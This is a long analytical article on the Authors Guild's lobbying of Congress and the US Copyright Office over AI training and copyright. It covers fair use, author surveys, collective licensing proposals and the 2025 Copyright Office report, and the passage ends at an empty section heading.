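# Mary Rasenberger and the Authors Guild: lobbying Congress and the US Copyright Office on AI and copyright

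## Who Mary Rasenberger is and how the Guild lobbies on AI

Mary Rasenberger is an American copyright lawyer and the chief executive of the Authors Guild, the largest organization of professional writers in the United States. Since 2023 she has led the Guild's effort to make AI companies get authors' permission and pay them before using their books to train generative AI. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new text after learning patterns from a huge body of existing text, called training data. Developers have copied millions of books and articles to train it, mostly without asking, and they argue that US copyright law allows this. The Guild disputes that claim in the courts, in Congress and before the US Copyright Office.

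Rasenberger worked on policy at the Copyright Office and later in private practice before she began leading the Guild in 2014. She was still chief executive in May 2026, when she joined a lobbying trip to Congress. On November 30 of that year, the Authors Guild (2026) announced a reorganization that brought in a new general counsel, Ian Rosenberg.

The Guild dates from 1912. Its members are journalists, translators and people who write nearly every kind of book, some with publishing houses and some self-published. The Authors Guild (2024) reported that 2,906 writers joined in 2023, taking its membership past 14,000. The Guild reviews members' contracts, gives them legal advice, lobbies on their behalf and files lawsuits.

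### Why a group that is suing also wants a law

Copyright covers the words an author writes. It does not cover the ideas, facts or style behind them. The owner alone may copy the text, sell it or adapt it, subject to some exceptions, and the exception at issue here is fair use, which permits certain copying without permission. The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors in each case:

- The purpose and character of the use: commercial copying counts against the copier, while a "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or meaning, counts in the copier's favor.
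- The nature of the work: a novel gets more protection than a directory or a news report.
- The amount taken: judges look at how much of the work the copier used and how important that part was.
- The effect on the market: copying that cuts into the work's sales or its value weighs against fair use.

Most of the Guild's difficulty is with the last of these. A company that copies millions of books may hurt authors as a group even though no single author can point to a lost sale. The Authors Guild (2023) therefore called fair use "ill-suited for mass use cases" in its July 2023 policy proposals and asked Congress to step in.

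The Guild also lost a similar case against Google, which it sued for scanning millions of library books. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Google's searchable database, which showed only snippets, was fair use. Defenders of AI training now cite that case. The Guild answers that Google built a search tool, whereas AI companies copy books to make text that competes with those books.

Litigation is also slow. The Guild and 17 fiction writers sued OpenAI in September 2023. According to the Authors Guild's *Artificial Intelligence*, an online log of its advocacy, the two sides did not file their opening motions for summary judgment until September 2026. The Guild expects a ruling in early 2027, and the judge will not decide until after that whether the case can cover a whole class of authors. A complete win would bring damages and perhaps an order against the defendants, but it would not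 create a disclosure rule or a licensing system for the industry. A final loss would leave the Guild with only Congress to turn to.

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights, writes the rules for registration and advises Congress. It cannot change the copyright statute, order a company to pay or decide a lawsuit. Its reports do not bind judges but can persuade them, and congressional staff read the reports too, which makes the Office worth lobbying.

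### The April 2023 listening session

The U.S. Copyright Office opened its AI work with four online listening sessions. Rasenberger spoke at the first, on April 19, 2023, and the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Literary Works, Including Software, Listening Session* (2023) contains a transcript of her argument.

Rasenberger began by saying that AI could help all writers write better, including writers with disabilities, and that about a quarter of the authors in a recent Guild survey already used it and found it very helpful. She backed the Copyright Office's refusal to register copyright in AI-generated text, arguing that protecting such text would encourage publishers to replace writers and would flood the market with cheap books. She also asked for payment for past training and for collective licensing, in which one organization licenses many authors' works together and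 shares out the fees. She said the Guild did not want to impede AI, but that writers who objected to training altogether should have a right to opt out. The Guild soon took a firmer position, proposing in July that developers get permission before training.

Her description of the technology was the weakest part. She said language models "merely re-scramble inputs" and add nothing new. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, had just explained to the panel why this is wrong. A model learns the abstract structure of language and narrative and recombines what it has learned, so its output usually has little connection to any one book. Sag conceded that large models can memorize and reproduce some of their training text, which gives authors a narrower and better complaint.

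A passage a few pages earlier in the transcript is attributed to Rasenberger but directly contradicts her. In it, the speaker compares AI to a human learning from books and denies that the output is a mash-up. The speaker was almost certainly Ali Sternburg of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, since the moderator had just called on Sternburg.

Other speakers thought it was too early for any new law. Jonathan Band, for the Library Copyright Alliance, called future problems "completely speculative" and urged the Office to apply existing doctrine generously. Rachel Brooke, for the Authors Alliance, a smaller group for authors who want their work to circulate widely, largely agreed and valued AI as a research tool. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that a finding against fair use would make training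 "effectively impossible." Rasenberger's answer to this argument was the collective license, under which developers would not have to trace every author.

Band also said that authors could already opt out by putting a notice on their websites that tells automated crawlers to stay away. Rasenberger replied that blocking crawlers removes a site from search engines, and that much of the text had come from pirated copies anyway. Her first objection no longer applied by September, when the Guild itself was showing authors how to block OpenAI's crawler specifically. Her second has held up much better, because a notice on an author's website does nothing about copies on pirate sites, and evidence from later lawsuits showed AI companies taking books from such sites.

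### What the surveys can support

Rasenberger drew on two surveys, one asking authors about AI, with just over 1,700 responses, and the Guild's periodic survey of authors' incomes, with almost 6,000. She told the Copyright Office that close to 90 percent of authors in the income survey believed they should be paid when their work is used to train AI. A month later, the Authors Guild's *Survey Reveals 90 Percent of Writers Believe Authors Should Be Compensated* attributed the same figure to the AI survey.

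Both attributions are probably correct, though one looks like a slip. The slides for the income survey, *U.S. Published Book Author Author Related Income 5-Year Study* (Hildick-Smith, 2023), list a section on generative AI in the table of contents, so that survey very likely included the question too. The published slides contain no results from that section, so Rasenberger's statement is the only source for the larger survey's 90 percent. The documented figure, from the 1,700, is the one to cite.

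Neither survey used a random sample. Organizations invited more than 280,000 authors to the income survey, and about 2 percent took part. Hildick-Smith shows that six organizations, the Guild first among them, supplied 64 percent of participants. The Guild gave no response rate for the AI survey, and authors who worry about AI were presumably more likely to answer it. Correcting for that bias could lower the 90 percent figure a fair amount and still leave a majority, but the bias matters more for closer results, such as the 65 percent who supported collective licensing (27 percent were unsure).

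Her figures on how writers use AI also need some care. Rasenberger said that only seven of the 1,700 reported work that was half or more AI-generated. The Authors Guild put this at 1.4 percent of those who use AI to generate text, but its other percentages imply that this group has about 27 people, and 1.4 percent of 27 is less than one person. The percentage probably refers to a wider group, though the number is very small either way.

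A second AI survey, which the Authors Guild published in December 2023, drew more than 2,400 responses. Ninety-six percent said that AI companies should need authors' consent and should pay them. Authors were split on whether they would license their own work. If they had control over how the AI used their work in its output, and extra pay for substantial use, 38 percent would agree, 33 percent would refuse and 29 percent did not know. If the company could not block prompts that mimic an author, 78 percent would refuse. So although nearly all the respondents want AI companies to need consent, that does not mean that most would join a voluntary license. Rasenberger had told the Copyright Office about a writer who lost 75 percent of her income to AI, but only 6 percent of respondents to the December survey knew of having lost work to it, and half could not tell.

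### The work in Congress

The Guild describes itself as the first group of creators to go to Washington about AI. It met lawmakers and their staff in April 2023, together with other creators' groups, and returned in June. By August it was leading a coalition of 12 organizations with a joint set of legislative proposals. The Guild also lobbied companies directly. In July more than 15,000 authors signed its open letter to the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and two other firms. In September, after months of talks with the Guild, Amazon began requiring people who self-publish through its Kindle service to disclose AI-generated content to the company.

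That July the Guild also submitted written testimony to the Senate's Subcommittee on Intellectual Property. By its own summary, the Guild asked Congress to require permission, payment and disclosure of training data, and to have companies pay writers for the use of their styles and names. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), the printed record of the July 12 hearing, lists five witnesses: executives from Stability AI, Adobe and Universal Music, the artist Karla Ortiz, and Sag. The Guild is not among them, and the list of submissions for the record does not include its statement. Sag made the opposing case in person, telling senators that training on copyrighted works is usually fair use.

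On July 16, 2025, the thriller writer David Baldacci, a Guild member, testified before the Senate's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. According to the Authors Guild, Baldacci said his son had asked ChatGPT for a plot in the style of a Baldacci novel, and within about five seconds it returned three pages with plot lines and character names from nearly all his books. He also disputed the comparison between AI and human readers, saying he had read John Irving for decades but could neither recite Irving nor write like him. At the same hearing, Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors in other cases, presented internal company documents about the use of pirate libraries.

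Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, testified on the other side. He argued for letting the courts work through fair use, and he could cite rulings from weeks earlier in which two federal judges in California had sided at least partly with AI companies that trained on books. Lee and Pritt were to some extent answering different questions. Evidence that a company pirated its books can be damning without settling whether training on a lawfully bought copy is fair use. The plot elements and familiar manner that Baldacci described may not amount to infringement, as the Guild's own 2023 proposals concede about imitations of an author's style. Baldacci also had a stake in the issue as a plaintiff in the Guild's suit against OpenAI.

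The Guild added in its account of the hearing that authors' earnings "were already declining." Its income survey supports this only in part. Among all participants, median income from writing and related work fell from $6,080 in 2017 to $5,000 in 2022. But Hildick-Smith found that among full-time authors who had first published by 2018, median book income rose over the next four years from $9,997 to $12,000, after inflation. Self-published authors accounted for much of that increase, while full-time authors with traditional publishers saw a 12 percent drop.

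Rasenberger attended that day but did not testify. She spoke with Hawley and with Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and said, "They've heard us and agree." Hawley, at least, did agree, since he had said flatly that AI companies train on stolen material.

The largest of these visits came on May 20 and 21, 2026. Rasenberger went with two Guild lawyers, Guild president W. Ralph Eubanks, and four authors, including Baldacci and Charles Graeber, a named plaintiff in the suit that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The Authors Guild's *Authors Go to Washington* lists twelve meetings, with six senators and six representatives. Three of the senators were Democrats and three were Republicans, but Scott Fitzgerald of Wisconsin was the only Republican among the representatives, although Republicans controlled the House.

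The delegation asked for consent before AI training, disclosure of past training, labels on AI output and action against foreign pirate sites, and it named bills for most of these requests. It also opposed a bill that the Guild regards as a federal book ban. The Guild's account of the meetings quotes Graeber, Eubanks and two other authors, Adriana Trigiani and Laura Pedersen, but not Rasenberger. Trigiani reported "enthusiastic bipartisan support." The firmest results the Guild listed were promises to follow up on the wording of legislation, which came from several offices, including Senator Adam Schiff's and Representatives Valerie Foushee's and Hank Johnson's.

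## What the Guild asked the Copyright Office to recommend

Most of what the delegation asked for in 2026 goes back to 2023, when the Guild worked out its proposals and submitted them to the Copyright Office. On August 30 of that year, the Office published a notice of inquiry, a formal call for public comments to help it decide what to advise Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), the Office asked whether AI called for new legislation, when training without permission is fair use, and whether copyright owners should have to opt in to training or merely be able to opt out. It also asked about licensing, including whether Congress should relax antitrust law so that owners could negotiate together. On the Guild's main legal difficulty, the Office asked whether harm to the market means harm to one book, to everything its author has written, or to that whole class of works.

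The Guild filed its main comments in October. According to its announcement, the comments repeated the requests it had made to Congress that summer, called for labels on AI output and proposed collective licensing as the way to obtain authors' consent and pay them. Much of the text was not new. For example, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* quotes a sentence on collective licensing from the October filing that also appears in the Authors Guild's *Legislative Proposals to Protect the Creative Professions and Mitigate Risk of Harm* (2023), which the Guild's coalition had issued on August 10. The August proposals give the fullest account of the licensing plan.

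In October, in a passage that Locus' *AI News* (2023) reprinted, the Guild also said that the leading models had trained on datasets of about 200,000 books. Every book dataset it knew of came from pirate sites, it said, but it did not know the source of datasets that companies kept secret. The number was probably too low, since two years later the Guild was writing of millions of pirated books.

### The December reply

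The Office also invited replies to the first round of comments. The Authors Guild (2023) used its reply, dated December 6, to answer AI companies and the law professors who largely agreed with them.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had told the Office that training does not exploit what copyright protects. OpenAI wrote that a model "is not interested in the expressive aspects of individual copyrighted works" but learns how words fit together and build up ideas. The Guild answered that an author's choice and arrangement of words is exactly what copyright covers. It compared OpenAI to a music plagiarist who admits being interested in the notes but not in the melody.

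The Guild is right that developers copy whole books, and OpenAI conceded in its own comments that it has to reproduce works to learn from their unprotected parts. The dispute is over what the company takes from those copies, and the Guild chose poor evidence on that point. It quoted congressional testimony by Chris Callison-Burch, the computer scientist from the April listening session, that models pick up ideas, opinions and some common-sense reasoning from their training text, but copyright doesn't protect any of these.

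Memorization was a better example. The Guild reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Bard had all produced identical passages from existing works, accurate paraphrases and the names of characters, but it gave no sample outputs or counts. Identical passages are strong evidence that a model has retained text. A correct plot summary is much weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the plot from reviews.

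On licensing, the companies argued that training uses so many works from the open web that nobody could get permission for them all. The Guild's first response was that a company cannot escape liability by infringing too many copyrights to count. This response assumes that the copying is infringement, which is the point in dispute.

The Guild's other, much better response was that judges decide fair use case by case, so a developer might need a license for a published novel but not for a social media post. This narrows the problem from most of the internet to commercially published work, whose owners are much easier to find. It also weakens an estimate from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told the Office that paying individual owners more than a negligible amount would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The firm based its estimate on the enormous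 number of works in training data, but the Guild was asking for payment for only some of them.

Price is still a problem. Meta said that a fair royalty for any one work would be "incredibly small," and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, warned that licensing could shut out small developers while paying authors almost nothing. The Guild replied that AI companies spend millions and even billions on development and computing power and can afford to pay writers too. That argument is much weaker for a university lab than for Google. The Guild also said that it could have delivered licenses if the companies had asked first, but this is hard to believe, because in the same paragraph it said that it and others were still building the licensing systems.

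The companies also relied on two software rulings from the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Sega v. Accolade*, a game maker had copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix*, a company had copied the PlayStation's internal software to build a program that played PlayStation games on a computer. The court found fair use both times because copying was the only way to get at the parts of the code that copyright does not protect. Google argued that training similarly takes works apart to build a mathematical model of language.

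The Guild replied that software is a special case. A program's functional parts are hidden until someone copies the code, and without fair use its owner would get a monopoly over ideas that only a patent should protect. A reader can find out what is in a novel without copying it. This is a real distinction, though a machine cannot analyze a novel without copying it. *Sony* is also awkward for the Guild because Connectix's program competed directly with Sony's console, and the court still ruled for Connectix.

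The Guild accused the companies of changing their analogies to suit the argument, describing a model sometimes as a reader who learns from books and sometimes as a mere calculation. The accusation is fair, but the Guild was also inconsistent. In August its coalition objected to the word "train" because it makes machines sound like readers. In December the Guild itself wrote that AI systems were "learning from" the expression in books.

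The last dispute was about piracy. Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag had conceded that it may be unfair for a commercial developer to bypass the market and take pirated copies. But they thought there were still strong arguments for fair use, because the public would otherwise lose useful products because of how the developer got its copies.

The Guild's reading of the statute is a stretch. It inferred from the first fair use factor, which covers commercial purpose, that judges should also consider whether the user knew its copies were pirated. But a use can be commercial regardless of what the user knew, and in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith has any role in fair use. The Guild was more persuasive when it argued that letting companies freely use pirated books gives pirates more reason to supply them. In 2025 the federal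 judge in the Anthropic case partly agreed with the Guild, holding that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. A company can comply with that ruling cheaply by buying one copy of each book, which earns the author a single royalty and gives her no say over training.

### How the licenses would work

The Guild proposed two kinds of license. The simpler one, a voluntary collective license, would work like this:

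1. An author registers with a collective management organization, of which each industry would have at least one. The license is non-exclusive, so she can still make her own deals.
2. The organization negotiates a fee with each AI company. In its July proposals the Authors Guild suggested that an arbitrator or the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets some royalty rates, could step in if talks failed. The August coalition left that out.
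3. The organization divides the money by a formula, which might count how many works an author has published, their type and length, and perhaps their sales.
4. It holds some money back for authors who have not registered but may do so later.

This kind of formula does not measure how much a model learned from any one book. A prolific romance writer could earn far more than someone who spent ten years on one novel.

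Antitrust law is an obstacle to the plan because it treats authors as competing businesses. If they agree on a price, the government or a customer could sue them for price-fixing. The Guild wanted Congress to prevent such suits over AI licenses, as the Copyright Act already does for some uses of music and for public broadcasting. In May 2024 it sent the Copyright Office a draft bill.

Other copyright owners were less sure they needed an exemption. In their comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, the main trade groups for publishers and film studios called a change in the law premature. The Copyright Alliance, a coalition of copyright owners, pointed out that many collective organizations already operate without an exemption, and suggested asking the Justice Department for guidance. One such organization, the Copyright Clearance Center, said in answers published by The Scholarly Kitchen (2023)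 that it already offered voluntary collective licenses for AI.

So an exemption is probably not essential, but writers have understandable reasons to want one. ASCAP and BMI, which license public performances of music, have long operated under antitrust settlements with the Justice Department, and two rivals had to settle private lawsuits. A large publisher can avoid this antitrust risk by negotiating alone, but novelists have little bargaining power unless they negotiate together.

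A voluntary license covers only the people who join, so it cannot deal with past training, in which developers copied books in bulk and may not know which ones. The Guild proposed extended collective licensing for these past uses, citing laws in Sweden and Denmark. An organization that represents many authors of a certain kind could license the work of all authors of that kind, including nonmembers, unless they opted out. Congress would have to pass a law to allow this. The Copyright Office would then approve organizations that could show broad membership, their members' consent and good governance. It would also make rules for notifying authors and letting them opt out, but it would not set the price of licenses.

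Suppose an organization licenses past training on novels to one AI company for $10 million. The license covers 10,000 novelists, of whom 6,000 have joined. For simplicity, assume that everyone gets an equal share and the organization has no costs.

A novelist who joined gets $1,000. In return she gives up any claim against that company for the training the license covers.

The license covers a novelist even if he never joined the organization, perhaps because he had never heard of it. His $1,000 stays in a $4 million reserve until he registers. The Guild did not say how long the money would be held, or who would get it if he never came forward. The voluntary license would have left his books out, and the company would have needed his permission separately.

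A novelist who opts out gets nothing from the license but keeps her right to sue. Opting out does not remove her novels from a model already trained on them, and if the courts decide that the training was fair use, she gets no payment.

The example also works only if the company wants to buy a license. An extended license would let an organization sell rights for a whole class of authors, but it would not force anyone to buy them. A company confident of winning on fair use would have little reason to sign, so the plan depends on the Guild first getting a favorable ruling or a new law.

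### Does an opt-out license count as consent?

The Guild was asking Congress to require permission while also proposing a license that treats an author's silence as permission. A novelist who has never heard of the organization has agreed to nothing. He might well have refused, as a third of the authors in the Guild's December 2023 survey said they would even on fairly good terms.

The Guild answered that the extended license could be limited to past use, as long as the law made clear that companies need permission from then on. That is a reasonable compromise, because nobody can ask permission for copying that has already happened, which leaves only late payment or a lawsuit. Class actions work in much the same way. Anthropic's settlement, for example, bound the authors and publishers it covered unless they opted out.

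The Guild said that an extended license could be confined to past use, but it did not say that it had to be, and it did not define past use. A company may sell a model for years after training it, and may use the same files to train the next one. If the license covered all of that, it would apply well into the future.

### The case for leaving the law alone

The Authors Alliance (2023) rejected the plan because it considered training fair use, which requires no license. It argued that training has a different purpose from the books themselves and that a chatbot does not replace a book someone wants to read. It added that judges should consider only the market for the particular book that was copied, and not the author's other books or similar works by other people. Under that rule, AI-written romance novels would not count against an AI company's fair use defense, no matter how many romance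 writers they put out of work.

The group also thought that licensing would fail in practice because the datasets are huge, many copyright owners are impossible to find, and it could not think of a suitable organization to run the system. The Copyright Office had considered extended licensing for mass digitization in 2011 and concluded in 2017 that it was premature. The Guild said that some of the groups concerned had seen no need for it then but had changed their minds because of AI. However, the Office found little support for extended licensing in the comments.

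Missing owners are a stronger objection to individual licenses than to extended ones, which exist partly to cover people nobody can find. Extended licenses still leave open who should get the missing owners' money. The August coalition pointed to groups that could run the system, such as the Authors Registry, which has distributed foreign royalties to American authors for over two decades. But passing on money that someone else has collected is much easier than negotiating with Google.

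Katherine Lee and other researchers noted in their comments that the relationship between fair use and the licensing market is circular. If a market for AI licenses exists, unlicensed training harms copyright owners more and is less likely to be fair use. But if training is fair use, nobody needs a license and the market may never develop. Each side can therefore cite the state of the market to support its view of the law.

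The Library Copyright Alliance's *LCA Comments on the Inquiry Concerning AI and Copyright* (2023) similarly argued that the Copyright Act could deal with AI without amendment. In its July principles, the Library Copyright Alliance (2023) had already called training "generally" a fair use under "well-established precedent." That was too confident, since no American court had yet ruled on training generative AI.

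The Authors Alliance recommended a "wait and see" approach. It cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law on online copyright, as an early statute that has drawn much criticism. This is a sensible warning against writing technical details into law too soon. But waiting had a drawback for authors, because developers kept training AI models in the meantime.

### The October 2025 White House comments

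On October 27, 2025, the Guild made its case for licensing again, this time to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked which federal rules were holding back AI. The Authors Guild (2025) argued that paying for books is no more a barrier than paying for electricity. It also said that companies need not license everything on the open internet and that its main concern was professional work.

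By then the Guild could cite many deals. Wiley, Taylor & Francis, HarperCollins, the Oxford and Cambridge university presses, News Corp, Reuters, *Le Monde* and *The Atlantic* had all announced AI licenses. These deals are good evidence that companies can license professional text, but weaker evidence of a market "growing by the day," as the Guild put it, because most of them dated from 2023 and 2024. The Guild itself said it understood that the big AI companies had turned down most recent offers.

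The deals also did not always give authors a choice. Copyright law allows a publisher that holds the rights to license a work without asking the author. Cambridge asked its authors to opt in, but Wiley, which expected to earn $44 million from AI licensing, confirmed that its authors could not opt out.

The collective options were also narrower than the Guild implied. The Copyright Clearance Center's 2024 license was meant for companies' internal use of AI, not for training public chatbots. Created by Humans, a licensing platform that partners with the Guild, lets authors choose their own terms, but the Guild did not say how many books the platform had licensed or what they had earned. Fully licensed models existed by 2025, but the text model the Copyright Office cited was a specialized legal one, and Meta maintained that nobody had shown licensed or public-domain data to be enough for a leading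 general model.

The Guild presented ASCAP, BMI, SoundExchange and the Mechanical Licensing Collective as models from the music industry for voluntary, free-market licensing, but they do not quite fit. SoundExchange and the Mechanical Licensing Collective administer licenses that Congress created and that copyright owners cannot simply refuse, while ASCAP and BMI work under court supervision.

The Guild's court evidence also needs careful reading. The Guild used the Anthropic settlement to argue that piracy costs more than licensing, and called the ruling behind it "conclusive." But that ruling was one trial judge's decision, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. The settlement also priced claims over pirated copies, not what a company would pay for a license. The Guild also quoted another federal judge's warning that AI could flood the market and undermine the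 incentive to write. That judge ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not produced enough evidence of such harm.

On licensing, the Guild asked for only one legislative change, the antitrust exemption. It did not mention extended collective licensing, perhaps because lawsuits had begun to look like a surer way to get paid for past training.

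## What the Copyright Office concluded in 2025 and how the Guild received it

On May 9, 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office released its report on AI training, the third part of its series on AI and copyright, after receiving more than 10,000 comments. The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. It considered noncommercial research likely to be fair use if the model cannot reproduce the works it was trained on. It considered fair use unlikely for copying expressive works from pirate sites to generate unrestricted, competing content when licenses are reasonably available. Most commercial chatbots fall somewhere between these two cases, though a company that trained on pirated novels is closer to the second.

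The Guild got much of what it wanted on fair use, but very little of the legislation it had asked the Office to recommend.

### Purpose and the kind of work copied

On the first factor, the Guild had argued that AI companies seek out books "precisely because of their expressive content." The U.S. Copyright Office quoted this and largely agreed. It rejected the companies' claim that training is "non-expressive," because models learn how authors choose and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. It also rejected the comparison with human learning, reasoning that a student cannot copy every book in a library for her own education, and that people remember what they read imperfectly, while developers make perfect copies.

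But the Office also concluded that training a general-purpose model on a large, varied dataset "will often be transformative." As an example, it said that Raymond Chandler's detective novel *The Big Sleep* has little in common with a language model that translates emails and corrects grammar. In the Office's view, how a company uses the finished model matters most. Training on books is highly transformative if the model only screens social media posts, but at best "modestly transformative" if the model writes for the same readers as the books. ChatGPT can do both kinds of work, so this test does not establish how transformative its training was.

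The Guild had also asked that knowingly using pirated books count against a company. The Office agreed, citing the Guild twice, but said piracy should not decide a case by itself. It reasoned that copyright owners may control access to their works even when someone wants a copy for a fair use. This is a better argument than the Guild's attempt to find a rule about piracy in the statute's reference to commercial purpose.

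The Guild had argued that the second fair use factor, the nature of the work, should weigh against training on books because books are highly creative. The Office cited this argument too and agreed that the factor favors the owners of more expressive works. This was a small win for the Guild, since the factor seldom decides a case and most of the books had already been published, which slightly helps the companies.

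### Copying whole books, and the dispute over guardrails

Developers usually copy entire books, which ordinarily counts against them under the third factor. The Guild had told the U.S. Copyright Office that the huge scale of the copying did not excuse it. The Office found copying whole books harder to justify for AI than for Google's book search, which needed complete copies to search the full text. A general-purpose model does not need any particular book. Still, the Office accepted that leading models may need enormous numbers of complete works, and that copying them could be reasonable if the purpose was transformative. It did not cite the Guild's comments in its discussion of this factor.

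The Office then considered guardrails, the measures a company takes to stop its system from reproducing the works it was trained on. Some filters block a user's request, and others catch copied text before the user sees it. A company can also give the model hidden instructions or train it to refuse. The Office said that the third factor should weigh less heavily against the company where these measures work, and that they may also make the use more transformative under the first factor.

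The Guild openly disagreed only with the report's treatment of guardrails. The Authors Guild's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part 3 of AI Report* (2025) argued that judges should ignore companies' current guardrails because companies change them regularly and "there is no assurance that today's guardrails will be there tomorrow."

The Google Books case is a problem for this argument. Google showed at most three snippets per search, each about an eighth of a page, and permanently blocked one page in ten. The appeals court counted those limits in Google's favor even though Google had chosen them itself. If a company later drops its guardrails, authors can challenge the new use. A court can also hold a company to its promises. In a lawsuit over song lyrics, Anthropic and a group of music publishers agreed to an order requiring Anthropic to maintain its guardrails.

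The Guild's concern is more persuasive when a company publishes its model for anyone to download. Users can then retrain the model and weaken its protections, and the developer cannot undo that. Hugging Face reported more than 6 million downloads of one version of Meta's Llama 3 in a single month. Even when a company keeps control of its model, AI filters are less predictable than Google's fixed limits. The Office acknowledged that no filter is infallible, and the music publishers had said that Anthropic's were easy to evade.

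So judges should probably give weight only to guardrails that a company can show are effective and likely to last. That would fit existing law, under which the defendant must prove fair use. Ignoring all guardrails would give companies less reason to build good ones.

Guardrails against copying do not prevent competition. A filter could stop an AI system from reproducing any sentence of a novelist's books, and the system could still write many new novels for the same readers.

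### Market dilution

The Office called this second problem market dilution, meaning harm to authors from large numbers of AI-generated works of the same kind, even when no single output copies a particular book. It used romance novels as its example. If thousands of AI-generated romances enter the market, human authors whose books helped train the AI will probably sell fewer copies. Readers will also have more trouble finding those authors' books.

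Dilution can cost authors money even if they keep all their readers. Suppose a subscription service divides $1 million a month among authors by how many of their pages subscribers read. If subscribers read as many human-written pages as before, but AI-generated books now account for a fifth of all pages read, the human authors share $800,000 instead of $1 million.

Rasenberger had warned the Office in April 2023 about a flood of cheap books. But in its section on dilution, the Office cited Universal Music, the Copyright Alliance, a science fiction writers' association and others, not the Guild. It also offered no sales figures for books. Its main real-world example was a musician whom prosecutors accused of collecting more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming AI-generated songs. That case shows how someone can drain a royalty pool, but it is little evidence of whether readers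 will choose AI novels over human ones.

The Office conceded that it was in "uncharted territory." Meta, Google and the Authors Alliance had told it that the fourth factor covers only harm to the market for the particular work copied. Meta cited *Sega v. Accolade*, in which the court refused to treat ordinary competition from new games as harm that defeats fair use. The Office answered that the statute covers any "effect" on the potential market. But the statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work," and the Office gave that phrase too little attention.

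That wording does not rule out dilution, because a flood of AI romances could reduce sales of a particular romance novel. It is harder to link that harm to the copying, since any one novel contributes almost nothing to a model and leaving it out would hardly reduce the number of AI romances. The best answer is the Supreme Court's instruction to judges to ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. Copying all the romance novels could do damage even though copying one would not.

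The Office also counted imitation of an author's style as market harm, although it acknowledged that copyright does not protect style as such. This is the least secure part of its theory, because the Office wrote in a footnote that the harm must arise from an interest that copyright protects.

Dilution was one of three kinds of market harm the Office described. Another was lost sales, which happen when a system gives users text so close to a book that they do not buy the book. The third was lost licensing income. The Office said this loss should count against fair use where licenses are available or likely to be, but that where licensing proves impossible, there is no market to harm and the fourth factor may favor the AI company.

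### What the Office recommended on licensing

The Guild had wanted Congress to help create a licensing system, but the Office preferred to wait:

| Issue | What the Guild wanted | What the Office recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licensing | Collective licenses, and a law requiring permission | Let the market develop without government intervention |
| Antitrust | An exemption from Congress | Guidance from the Justice Department, including on the benefit of an exemption |
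| Extended collective licensing | A law allowing it, mainly for past training | Consider it for particular kinds of work if the market fails |
| Opt-outs | No rule making authors opt out of future training | Agreed, because such a rule conflicts with the principle of consent |

The U.S. Copyright Office cited the Guild on all four issues but did not side with it on all of them. The Office thought voluntary licensing could work where buyers can get a lot of valuable material from a few owners, as with popular music and stock photographs, but it was not convinced that licensing could supply everything AI developers need.

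The Office saw an important role for collective licensing and noted that courts do not treat it as inherently anticompetitive. Guidance from the Justice Department would make authors' groups more confident about negotiating together, but it would not protect them from private lawsuits, whereas an antitrust exemption could.

The Guild had unintentionally helped the case for delaying government intervention. It opposed compulsory licensing, in which the government lets companies use works without permission at a set price, and argued that there was no sign AI licensing markets had failed. The Office used much the same reasoning to conclude that any government intervention was premature.

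That reasoning makes sense for future training but much less for past training. The Guild designed its extended licenses mainly to pay authors for past copying, which a growing market for new licenses will not do. The Guild had also proposed extended licenses for some future uses. These would cover work whose creators do not normally earn money from it, and professional writers would be represented by their own organizations. The Office described both proposals but did not recommend either.

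### How the Guild presented the report

The Guild praised the report as "thoughtful and balanced" and said its conclusions matched most of the Guild's "analysis and recommendations." It also said the Office had cited its comments "more than a dozen times." The comments do appear in at least 14 footnotes, but in some of those the Office only recorded an argument, such as the Guild's claim that AI companies can afford to pay writers.

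The Authors Guild's announcement accurately described most of the report's fair use analysis but not its recommendations. It did not mention antitrust or extended collective licensing, the two issues on which the Guild had wanted Congress to act. The Guild also told members that the report showed licensing to be "not only feasible but already occurring," but left out the Office's warning that existing deals do not prove that licensing can work for all AI training.

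In several places, the Guild made the Office sound firmer than it was. The Guild said the Office had noted that training sets "usually include expressive works," but in that passage the Office was summarizing comments, including the Guild's own. The Guild also said the Office had found the use of AI models to be commercial. The Office said this depends on the particular use, and that a company giving a model away might not be using it commercially.

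The Guild quoted the Office's strongest sentence, which says that using "vast troves" of works commercially to make competing content goes beyond established fair use. The Guild replaced the words "especially where this is accomplished through illegal access" with an ellipsis. The shortened sentence still supports the Guild, but the omitted words show how much piracy mattered to the Office's conclusion.

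### Perlmutter's dismissal and the report's standing

The Office released the report as a "pre-publication version," explaining that members of Congress and others had asked about it. It promised a final version "in the near future" and expected no substantive changes, but had not published a final version by the end of 2025. The draft has at least one error. Its text attributes *Sega v. Accolade* to the Second Circuit, although the footnote correctly cites the Ninth.

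The report came out the day after President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and the day before the White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Guild called Perlmutter's dismissal wrongful. Many of her supporters blamed the report for it, and the timing makes that plausible, but the White House gave no public reason.

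Perlmutter sued, arguing that the president had no power to remove her. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let her return to work while the case continued, and in 2026 she testified before Congress on legislation.

None of this changes the report's legal status, since it never bound judges. Opponents can easily belittle the report because the final version is missing, but a court raised the more serious challenge to its theory of dilution.

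### Two judges disagree

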